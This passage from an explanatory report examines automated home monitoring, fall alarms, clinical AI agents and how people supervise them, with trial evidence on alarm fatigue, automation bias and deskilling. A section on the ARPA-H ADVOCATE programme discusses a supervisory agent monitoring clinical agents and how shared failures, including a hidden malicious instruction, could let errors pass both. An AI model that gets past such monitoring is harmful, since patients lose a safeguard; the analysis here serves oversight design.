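New deadline = min(old deadline, current time + waiting time for the current R)

In staged trials, the system raised an alarm 60 seconds after a fall alone. When the researcher fell and then lay down, the system detected the lying an average of 6.9 seconds after the fall. R rose to 0.90, and the alarm came 20 seconds later, 26.9 seconds after the fall.

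The shorter wait saves 33 seconds, which makes little difference if a relative needs half an hour to arrive. It also gives someone who has just fallen, and may be winded or shaken, less time to answer. Half a minute could matter in a cardiac arrest, but only if the alarm reaches somebody who can start resuscitation.

Sleep is a bigger problem, because someone who dozes off on the sofa and doesn't hear the question will set off the alarm after a minute. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa, and repeating the question. They have not measured how often these false alarms would happen. One researcher acted out all 25 physical trials, and another 105 trials fed ready-made signs straight into the software. The trials show that the rules run as written, but they don't measure how well the system distinguishes a fall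 from a nap.

The cost of an error depends on the step.

| Step | Cost if nothing is wrong | What can go wrong if the person needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the resident | An interruption, or a broken night | She is confused or embarrassed and says "okay" |
| Wait | None | Help comes later, which matters most in a cardiac arrest or a stroke |
| Call a relative | Worry, and perhaps a wasted journey | The relative misses the call or wrongly decides that all is well |
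| Call emergency services | An ambulance that somebody else may need, and perhaps a forced door | The crew cannot find the address or get in |

It makes sense for the agent to contact the resident first, because false alarms cause more trouble with each further step. But if a relative doesn't answer a call, the agent should move to the next step, because the relative may be asleep or at work.

### Why about 2% of alarms are real

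If a resident has one real fall a year and the system raises one false alarm a week, only one of the year's 53 alarms is real, a positive predictive value of about 2%. Cutting false alarms to one a month would raise this value to only about 8%.

A study in Berlin produced a similar figure. In *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025), 180 people received motion sensors, an emergency button and a necklace that detects falls. The year-long study recorded 1,897 alarms, half of them accidental. Only 22, or about 1%, were emergencies in which the person needed help. Excluding the many tests, notifications and technical messages, and a few alarms that staff did not classify, raises the share of emergencies to 2%.

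Staff initially classed 55 alarms as emergencies. In 12 of these cases a contact person reported that everything was fine, and in ten the service called a locksmith but cancelled some of the visits. A key safe by the front door would make such false alarms cheaper and let helpers in sooner after a real fall.

Asking the resident first can make a much larger share of the alarms passed on to others real. If she cancels nine out of ten false alarms, about five a year reach her daughter, along with the real fall, so about one call in six is real. If the daughter can rule out four-fifths of the remaining false alarms by phone, emergency services receive about one false call a year for each real one. This assumes that the real fall is passed on at every step. If people who need help say "okay" one time in ten, one fall in ten will not be reported to anyone.

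Being on call can also burden relatives. Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *CAREGIVER RESPONSES TO REMOTE ACTIVITY MONITOR ALERTS OF PERSONS WITH DEMENTIA*, note that earlier research found alerts from remote activity monitors reassuring at some times and highly stressful at others. Among the 62 caregivers they studied, the number of alerts declined over the first six months, possibly because the settings improved or because people used the system less.

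### Detecting dementia from movement and behaviour

Sensors that stay in a home for years might pick up changes too slow for anyone to notice. Ehsan Adeli, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, hopes to use them to detect Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions earlier. Weiler (2026), in *Could computer vision help spot dementia early?*, lists possible signs such as a changed gait, agitation, or sitting in front of the television for hours. Adeli recently launched a centre for this work with funding from the US National Institutes of Health.

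These are aims. In a more modest result, a model can recognize actions in hospital video, such as adjusting a bed or putting slipper socks on a patient, according to Stanford HAI. In the same article, Adeli hopes the work will "potentially revolutionize the early diagnosis" of cognitive decline, but recognizing an action is much easier than detecting from how someone performs it that they are developing dementia. Stanford Translational AI Lab's *News, Events & Media Coverage* describes an app, still in development, for assessing thinking, movement and everyday activities in older people at risk.

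To show that early detection works, researchers would need to record people before anyone knew their diagnosis, follow them for years and compare the predictions with clinical examinations. Accuracy would have to be very high. If 5% of the people monitored had undiagnosed dementia, and the system had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, about two-thirds of those it flagged would not have the disease. Some might be flagged because arthritis or a new medicine had changed how they walk, and the message would frighten them needlessly.

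Home sensors have an advantage over a yearly appointment because they can compare people with their own past. This may be more useful for tracking people already diagnosed with dementia than for detecting new cases. Weiler notes that clinicians lack good tools for tracking, and since these patients have already been diagnosed, a false positive could not lead to a mistaken diagnosis of dementia.

### What controlled trials have found

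Most trials of home monitoring have tested whether people do better when somebody installs sensors and responds to them. The largest in dementia is ATTILA, an English trial reported in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole et al., 2021). A US trial, reported in *A mixed-methods, randomized, controlled evaluation of remote activity monitoring* (Gaugler, Rosebush et al., 2022), let caregivers follow the activities of a person with dementia for 18 months. The Berlin study, which was not randomized, compared its participants with similar people from insurance records.

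Home monitoring is also common for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, because weight gain and breathlessness can be warning signs of a crisis. Chaudhry and colleagues (2010) tested a daily automated phone call in the United States, and Koehler and colleagues (2018) tested monitoring by a staffed medical centre in Germany.

| Study | Participants | Result with monitoring (95% confidence interval) |
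|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 495 people with dementia | Rate of moving into care 0.84 times that of the control group (0.63 to 1.12) |
| Gaugler and colleagues | 179 caregivers | Lower odds of emergency visits; less frequent falls |
| Zoellick and colleagues | 180 people aged 75 or over and 708 controls | Emergency contacts 0.89 times as frequent (0.62 to 1.28); hospital admissions 1.23 times (0.95 to 1.60) |
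| Lu and colleagues | 130 older people receiving home care | Better quality of life at 6 months but not clearly at 12; no difference in daily functioning or depression |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 1,653 people with heart failure | 52.3% readmitted or dead within 180 days, against 51.5% |
| Koehler and colleagues | 1,538 people with heart failure | 4.9% of days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions, against 6.6% |

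In ATTILA, the control group could also have smoke detectors, carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm, so the trial measured the benefit of adding further devices. Before adjustment, people offered the further devices moved into care at 0.75 times the rate of the control group, a difference close to statistical significance. But this group happened to be slightly more capable at the start. The devices installed often did not match those recommended in the assessments, which Howard and colleagues say is normal in English social care. The trial is therefore a fair test of the service people get, but a weaker test of what the technology could do.

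Fewer people in the full-technology group moved into care because they could no longer manage daily activities (14, against 29 in the comparison group), and more moved because of worries about safety (12 against 4). Sensors may have shown relatives risks they felt they couldn't ignore. But the numbers are small and the researchers compared several reasons, so these differences could be due to chance.

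Participants with the full technology also rated their health lower. Over two years they had 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines length and quality of life), equivalent to about 38 days in full health. This is weak evidence that the devices did harm, because caregivers' ratings showed no such difference, and neither did the change in participants' own ratings since the start of the trial.

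Gaugler and colleagues' result is more encouraging but fragile. The result for falls was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers examined several outcomes, including wandering. Caregivers reported the outcomes in surveys. They knew whether they had the system, and those who did may have been calmer about small incidents.

The Berlin participants made little use of what they were offered, and most did not use the social service. Unusual sensor patterns triggered 14 alarms, none of which led to anything serious. The pandemic disrupted both this study and Lu and colleagues' trial, whose analysis was missing a third of the randomized participants. The Berlin system is no longer on sale, so even a good result would have been of limited use to buyers.

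The heart failure trial by Chaudhry and colleagues relied on patients to phone in, and many stopped doing so. In the trial by Koehler and colleagues, a centre had doctors and nurses available day and night, and fewer of the centre's patients died. Having staff always available may explain the better result, but the trials were eight years apart and enrolled different kinds of patients.

### Controllers, robots and dispensers

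Some systems do more than raise an alarm. *DOMUS* (Spoladore, Mahroo and Sacco, 2022) describes a home controller for frail residents that adjusts indoor comfort and helps with preparing meals. Ragusa and colleagues place it at A3 and M2, one of the two most advanced systems in their review that act without confirmation. It was easy to use in early tests. Despite its high action level, it is not especially dangerous, because a resident who feels cold can turn the heating back up. The risk would be greater for someone who cannot feel or report the cold.

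The bed-exit robots tested by Hunt and colleagues tell patients to stay in bed, which gives a nurse on a ward time to arrive. At home there may be no one to wait for, so a robot would help more by switching on a light or bringing a walking frame.

False alarms would also be more of a nuisance at home, where the robot would be present every night. In one part of the test, each student made 15 attempts to get up, about five of which were feints. If the published accuracy of 79.65% comes from these attempts, the system raised a false alarm for about 60% of the feints, since all its errors were false alarms. The students also used the robot's touch screen about twice as often as its voice control, but someone lying on the floor may not be able to reach the screen.

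A telepresence robot carries a camera and a screen so that a relative or nurse can look around and talk to the resident. Ragusa and colleagues describe one, tested in a real home, that drives itself to a place its operator chooses. The operator can still take control. Such a robot could save a relative a trip after a false alarm, but an operator can also send it into the bedroom unannounced. The resident should be able to decline a visit as they would a phone call, except in an agreed emergency.

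An automatic medication dispenser holds sorted doses under lock. At the set time it sounds a reminder and releases a dose, and some models alert a relative if nobody takes it out. An empty compartment doesn't prove that anyone swallowed the tablets. Unlike an insulin pump, the dispenser usually measures nothing about the patient, so if a resident fainted yesterday from low blood pressure, it will still release her blood pressure tablet this morning. A pharmacist also has to set a rule for late doses, since taking two close together is harmless with some medicines and dangerous with others. Health Data Management points out that somebody has to be responsible for the next step after a clinical alert, which here means finding out why the person missed a dose.

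The companion robot ElliQ adapts its reminders to the user's habits. Users can choose to share a weekly report with a clinician, who is responsible for any medical interpretation. Ragusa and colleagues note that some people may find the robot's unprompted remarks intrusive, and that users may need help to understand what it is for. Its makers do not offer it for managing illness, but a lonely user may still tell it about chest pain, so even a companion robot needs a safe way to respond.

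### Prompting and the right to refuse

A prompt such as a reminder to take a walk can support people's independence by helping them do something they want to do and could otherwise forget, or override it by repeating somebody else's wish until they give in. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) cites design guidelines that treat older people's sense of control as a core requirement alongside safety.

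There is some evidence that assistance can build skills. *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) describes Landuran and colleagues' study of a home assistance platform for people with intellectual disability. Over six months, its users improved more on average in home skills and self-determination than a comparison group that played tablet games. The results appear to be based on people's perceptions of these changes. They may not apply to people with dementia, who gradually lose skills and may need prompts to replace a skill rather than teach it.

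Prompts can also give more help than a person needs. If a kitchen assistant lists every step of making tea, a person who needs help with only one step gets less practice at the rest. A better design would wait until the person gets stuck, give a hint, and offer full instructions only if the hint fails.

Refusal is hardest to handle after a fall. Meng and colleagues cite research suggesting that many older people don't use their alarm pendants in an emergency because they don't want to burden others. An automatic call would help people who cannot press the button, but it would override the choice of those who have decided not to. Silence could mean either, so the system should treat it as a possible need for help. But a resident who says clearly that she has slipped, isn't hurt and will get up by herself should be able to stop the call.

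A resident who says "okay" may turn out to be wrong. In Meng and colleagues' system, the software then ignores that she is lying down until she gets up. If she finds that she can't get up, nothing happens unless she asks for help or another sign appears. Asking her again after ten minutes would cover this case while still respecting her answer. Residents could agree to this in advance and also choose whom the system calls first.

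The robot's "stop" command halts its movement without cancelling the alarm. This works well because someone may not want a machine near them but still want help from a person. Ending an alarm takes two "reset" commands within ten seconds, and the physical buttons have no reset function. This prevents accidental cancellation, but a resident whose speech the software doesn't recognize could be unable to call off a false alarm.

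Dementia does not remove the right to refuse. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice is not enough to show that they can't. A person may be able to decide about a sensor in the hall but not about a complicated change of medicine, and this ability may vary from day to day. A motion sensor or a dispenser cannot assess it. If a resident refuses a tablet, the dispenser can remind her once more, record the refusal and alert an agreed nurse or relative, who can ask whether she has a reason, such as dizziness after taking it.

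People can also refuse the whole system. A relative may want sensors for reassurance, while the resident may accept a higher risk of lying on the floor after a fall to avoid being watched. Research often captures the resident's side poorly. For *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025) studied three English local authorities that use home sensors. They interviewed 51 staff and others involved in running the services, 16 relatives and other unpaid carers, and only three people who had the sensors in their homes. They were told that the sensors increased independence and reassured families, but found limited evidence of these effects.

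## How people supervise these systems

Nearly every system described so far relies on a person to catch its mistakes. That person may be the doctor who signs a drafted order, the surgeon beside a robot, or the relative who answers a fall alarm. Some can prevent an error, some can only limit the harm, and some learn of the error days later.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the system and stop it when something goes wrong, or review its actions afterwards.

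| Form of supervision | Example | What the person must know | Time available | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A doctor signs a drafted potassium order | The reasons for the order, and anything the draft leaves out | As long as the treatment can wait | Everything, because nothing has happened yet |
| Watching, with the power to stop | A surgeon supervises a robot that mills bone | What the machine is about to do, and what an error looks like | The time between an error and the harm, often seconds | The rest of the movement, but not the cut already made |
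| Reviewing afterwards | A diabetes nurse goes through a month of insulin pump data | What normal results look like over many decisions | Days or weeks | The settings for future doses, but not past doses |

Approval protects the patient most, but approving an order properly takes almost as much information as making the decision from scratch. Checking the date of the potassium result, the patient's kidney function and the other medicines may take a doctor almost as long as writing the order. The doctor can save time by signing without these checks, but the signature then adds little safety, even if it meets the legal requirement for oversight.

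A person watching one of these systems can prevent harm only if they can notice an error and react in time. A surgeon supervising SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, has about three seconds to read each instruction. Stopping the system also has to be safe. A bone-milling robot can just stop, but a patient whose ventilator stops has no air, so the person watching must be able to start ventilating by hand.

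Reviewing takes the least staff time and can reveal patterns, such as a pump that gives slightly too little insulin every night. It suits actions with small, reversible effects. But reviewers can easily miss rare errors. If a system makes one serious mistake in 1,000 actions, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one.

Many systems combine these forms of supervision. The wearer of an insulin pump requests each mealtime dose, can suspend the pump at any time, and reviews the stored data with a doctor or nurse at appointments.

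### How long patients wait for a takeover

A takeover happens when a person takes control from an automatic system. The person has to notice the request, get to the patient or the controls, work out what has happened, and act. If one person covers many rooms, patients may also have to wait when several need help at once.

Suppose one supervisor covers 20 rooms. Each room needs a takeover every four hours on average, and each takeover takes six minutes on average.

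Requests per hour: λ = 20 / 4 = 5

Takeovers the supervisor can complete per hour: μ = 60 / 6 = 10

Share of time the supervisor is busy: ρ = λ / μ = 0.5

If requests arrive at random and the durations also vary at random (following an exponential distribution), the average wait before the supervisor starts is:

Wait = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.5 / (10 − 5) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes

Half the requests get immediate attention, and the other half wait 12 minutes on average. The supervisor is idle half the time, but if a manager adds rooms to fill that time, the wait grows much faster than the number of rooms.

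| Rooms | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 54 minutes |

A patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage after four or five minutes without oxygen. When this supervisor covers 20 rooms, about 36% of requests wait longer than four minutes, so the supervisor can't be the main safeguard against a ventilator fault. Even if ventilator requests went to the front of the queue, they would wait three minutes on average unless the supervisor interrupted other work to answer them. Somebody therefore has to be near the bed, as intensive care nurses are.

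A six-minute wait makes no difference when a patient at home declines slowly, over days or weeks. If each home needs one six-minute check a week, a supervisor handling the same five checks an hour could cover 200 homes in a 40-hour week. The main danger in these cases is that the system does not detect the decline and so never alerts the supervisor.

Waits are shorter when supervisors share the work. Two people who jointly cover 40 rooms keep the average wait to two minutes, because one is often free while the other is busy. But if one is off sick, requests arrive as fast as the other can handle them, and the queue keeps growing.

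The formula also assumes that the rooms need help independently. A network failure or a faulty software update could affect all 20 at once, and the last patient would then wait nearly two hours (19 × 6 = 114 minutes). A hospital therefore needs a plan for such failures as well as enough staff for an ordinary day.

### Alarm fatigue

False alarms also take up the supervisor's time. If half of the five requests per hour were false alarms and designers eliminated them, the average wait would fall from six minutes to two.

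False alarms affect how people respond to real ones. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units in San Francisco, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false.

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) used video of nurses at work. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This fits alarm fatigue, although a hectic shift could also cause both more alarms and slower responses.

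Those studies measured ordinary bedside monitors. Much of the evidence about fatigue from AI alerts is testimony. In IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the cancer nurse Melissa Beebe says there are so many false alarms that she finds it hard to tell which alerts are accurate. Some flag a bowel movement as an emergency. Michelle Collins, the dean of a nursing college, says in the same article that software misses signs nurses pick up, such as odours and facial expressions. She adds that people make mistakes too and that rejecting the technology completely would be foolish.

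Nurses can't always ignore an alert they distrust. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* uses Epic's first sepsis model as an example of how hospitals can make an imperfect product part of their policy and leave nurses to deal with its flaws. Epic says studies in clinical settings found that the model improved outcomes. Requiring nurses to respond to every alert takes time from other patients, but if they are allowed to dismiss alerts, they will eventually dismiss a correct one.

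### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, is a particular problem when people approve drafts, and the record doesn't show how carefully they checked each one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions, in three of the six cases according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx.

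Doctors given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. AI-Rx reports an effect of 14 points rather than the 11.6-point difference between these averages, presumably because the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, doctors given the flawed suggestions scored about 23 points lower on those cases.

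AI training and the freedom to reject advice did not fully protect doctors in the trial from wrong suggestions. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the gap between the groups may exist because correct suggestions helped the comparison group. The training may also have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show this because every doctor took it.

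*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong in doctors when the AI's explanation came first.

This is a problem for drafted orders, because the approver always sees the software's proposal first. For dangerous medicines, the software could ask the doctor to enter a dose before it shows its own, then flag any difference. Doing this for every order would lose much of the time that drafting saves, so a hospital would have to choose which orders are worth the effort of an independent judgement.

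### Loss of skill

People who take over from a machine need skills that they have less reason to practise when they use it. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and after an AI tool was introduced. In the second period, the tool was on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage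 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Loss of skill is one possible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer growths. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

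The results with the tool switched on give a further reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%, although chance could explain the difference. If the tool helps and the patients were comparable, the rate should have risen instead. Advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any extra misses were probably mostly among less dangerous growths.

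If the drop is real, some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the tool and 22.4% without it, so the tool seems to add about three percentage points. But detection with the tool was no higher than in the first period.

A larger study found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved in unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change.

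This study also has a problem with comparability, because the unaided group had more invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%). *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this to unmeasured differences between the patients. It also says that studies of skill loss differ too much in length, patients and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

In a response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a misjudgement at the bedside, from a gradual shift in which doctors practise one part of a task less and pay more attention to others. They don't consider this shift harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend separately measuring performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

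This is sensible advice, but the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived. If their skills really declined, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń's team call their findings hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials. Such a trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

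The risk may be greater with machines that act. If software adjusted every ventilator on a unit, nurses and doctors would have far less manual practice than the Polish doctors had, but they would still need the skill for cases the software could not manage.

### What nurses told the AI Now Institute

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a US research organization critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report on nurses' experience with AI. It opens with a fictional nurse whose story combines the experiences of several real nurses. She spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the AI scheduling system, and on her shift she checks AI-written summaries and orders for errors. The report then examines a scheduling tool, a patient monitor and Epic's charting software.

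Gelonghui's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that the researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six US states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to one union, National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is small and can't show how common these experiences are or how hospitals differ.

The nurses reported that Timpani, the scheduling tool, had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA Healthcare, the hospital chain that uses it, replied that the views of 16 union members do not show how effective the software is. Wells and Park also found that hospitals often don't tell nurses what has changed, and that it is unclear who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

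A scheduling tool affects treatment indirectly, by changing how many people are available to supervise the machines that provide it. In the earlier calculation, two supervisors kept waits short, but one could not keep up.

HCA says nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a summary of a Wired investigation. Nurses told Wired that they now spend more time trading shifts and appealing schedules. Both accounts can be true, since a manager may have the authority to change a schedule but lack the time, or a nurse may not know whom to ask. One of the nurses, Amber Retzloff, said she had delayed care for the sickest patients to guide less experienced colleagues. She is a leader in the same union, so her account is not fully independent of the report.

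Clinical scores can also be hard to override. Advisory Board (2024) describes a survey, apparently by the same union, in which 40% of nurses at facilities with automated risk predictions said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Preventing edits can be reasonable, because they would make the scores harder to evaluate, but nurses then need another way to record a disagreement and act on it.

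Wells and Park are openly critical of AI, which they call a marketing term more than a coherent technology. They also reject the idea that the US has a shortage of nurses and blame understaffing on cost-cutting. The union opposes AI more strongly than most US unions do, as Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* explains. This probably affected which experiences people brought to the focus groups. The report is good evidence that these failures of supervision can happen, but not of how often they do. The report is right that technical benchmarks are not enough, because a tool can be accurate even when nobody on the night shift can overrule it.

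### Where AI saves staff time

Other nurses evidently find AI useful. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that the share of nurses who use it daily has doubled to 32%. They use it mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work.

The largest reported time savings are in paperwork. *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an article from the hospital group Advocate Health in Fierce Healthcare, reports that more than 80% of users say they save meaningful time with software that listens at the bedside and drafts notes. Nurses helped design the system, and the nurse who gave the care reviews every draft. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that Mercy Health cut the time nurses spend on end-of-shift notes by 83%.

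These figures come from organizations with an interest in the tools' success. A randomized trial of 238 doctors, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. It compared two note-writing products with usual practice. One reduced the time spent on notes by about 10%, and the other made no clear difference. A nurse's end-of-shift note is a different task, so the savings could be larger, but they depend on how long nurses spend checking the drafts.

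The system may also save time for some people while adding work for others. HCA Healthcare (2025) says Timpani has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours since it launched at nine sites in 2023. Even 900 hours would be only about an hour a week per site, and nurses may spend more time than that appealing their schedules. A fair measurement would count the time of everyone affected, including time spent correcting errors.

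### Software that supervises other software

An agent that talks to thousands of patients at all hours produces far more output than people can read. ADVOCATE, a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H, is therefore funding both clinical agents for heart disease and a supervisory agent that monitors them.

The plan that ARPA-H announced in January 2026 calls for clinical agents to read patients' records, help with appointments, advise on diet and physical therapy, write and change prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. Some of these tasks would be A3 on the action scale. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI* describes the original 39-month schedule, during which ARPA-H would drop weaker teams.

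ARPA-H has since chosen the teams, and the programme now has $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are developing clinical agents for heart failure, and must apply to the FDA for authorization within 24 months of the award. Stanford University is developing the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will bring the agents into health systems, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

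Haider Warraich, who manages the programme, considers the supervisor the harder part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The supervisor has to work for any disease, and he would like it to be open source. Three teams are working on clinical agents, but only one, at Stanford, is working on the supervisor, so there is no alternative if its design doesn't work well.

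Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. If a clinical agent recommended doubling a patient's diuretic, a drug that removes excess water, an outlier filter would first check for anything unusual about the recommendation. Fixed rules would then screen it, perhaps for a missing kidney test. Finally, an auditing agent would investigate in depth and explain its verdict on each claim, and a person could inspect those explanations.

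Starting with checks that need few resources makes it practical to monitor everything. But if only unusual recommendations reach the later stages, a common mistake could pass because it looks normal. In the intensive care benchmark described earlier, many of the harmful recommendations were standard treatments that were wrong for the particular patient.

ARPA-H wants the supervisor to detect unsafe recommendations in real time. Detection protects the patient only if the software can hold back the recommendation or a person responds quickly enough. If the agents made 10,000 recommendations a day and the supervisor flagged 1% for human review, staff would have 100 to check. At six minutes each, the reviews would take ten hours a day, and staff would face the same queues and alarm fatigue as before.

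### Whether both programs would miss the same error

A supervisor adds much less safety if it tends to fail in the same cases as the agent it monitors. Suppose a clinical agent makes 100 errors, and the supervisor misses 10% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, ten errors reach patients. Now suppose 30 of the 100 errors have a cause that also misleads the supervisor, so it misses all 30. It still misses 10% of the other 70, so 37 errors reach patients, nearly four times as many.

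The most obvious shared cause of failure is an error in the patient's record. If the record omits a medicine the patient takes, both agents may approve a dangerous combination. Agents built on the same language model, or on models trained on similar text, may share the same gaps in medical knowledge. A malicious instruction hidden in a document could also affect both agents, as could an outage at a company that hosts both.

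Some parts of the programme should reduce this overlap. The supervisor comes from a different team than the clinical agents, and its fixed rules do not share a language model's tendencies. Updoc's agent also has its own rules, written by clinicians, that check every proposed action before the software carries it out. But rules can't correct a wrong record, so the supervisor needs information from elsewhere, such as the pharmacy's list of medicines collected or the patient's answer to a direct question.

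The evaluators could measure the overlap by planting errors of different kinds, including false entries in test records, and counting how many get past both programs. They would need a detection rate for each kind, because a supervisor could catch 90% of all errors but none of those caused by a missing medicine. Once the system is in use, staff should also review a random sample of the recommendations that the supervisor passed. If 37 in 10,000 are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 31% chance of containing at least one error, so the review would have to be large or continue for a long time. Patients can report some of the remaining errors if they can reach a nurse by a phone line that depends on neither program.

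## Testing an acting system before patients depend on it

People and supervisory software both miss errors, so developers need to find as many as they can before patients depend on a system. High accuracy on stored data is not enough for a system that acts, because its actions change what happens next.

Suppose developers use old records to test software that sets the oxygen supply of ventilated patients. At ten o'clock the doctor left the oxygen at 50%, but the software would have cut it to 35%. At eleven the patient was stable but still getting 50%. The test counts one disagreement and continues from a state that the patient might never have reached under the software. At 35% the patient might have run short of oxygen, or might have been fine and come off the ventilator sooner. The developers can't tell which from the record. Software that matches the doctors 95% of the time could therefore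 be safe or dangerous, depending on what the other 5% of its decisions would have led to. Weighting the records, as in the vasopressin study, helps only where some doctors did what the software would have done.

Developers need to test in stages that gradually expose patients to more risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of software for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, proposes six stages, from tests on old records through a silent trial to a randomized trial and monitoring in use. A machine that acts also needs limits on its use, a hazard analysis and, where possible, testing in simulation before it gets near a patient.

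### Limits of use and hazard analysis

Developers first have to state which patients, settings and tasks the system is for. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a doctor's appointment, at a Boston clinic. The study admitted only adults who were already patients there, had a single complaint and did not need emergency care. It excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them.

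Utah has set limits for an AI agent that renews prescriptions, made by the company Doctronic. The agent covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

Developers can use limits like these to identify which cases their tests have to cover, but the limits don't show whether the system will detect that a case has gone outside them. For example, a patient may book an appointment about a cough and mention suicidal thoughts halfway through the chat.

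Hazard analysis identifies ways the system could cause harm while operating within its limits. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robot arms that support women with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers drew the procedure as a series of steps and asked what would happen if each step did not occur, occurred without a reason, came too early or too late, or had a wrong value. If the X-ray comes too early, for example, the patient may still be moving, and staff may have to repeat it.

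They then used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands and interactions that can occur even when every part works as designed. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement without checking the safety margins, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from somebody misreading what the robot was doing, and tests of the individual parts would not have revealed them. The team changed the requirements so that the system blocks the X-ray until the patient is ready and still, and checks her posture again whenever it changes.

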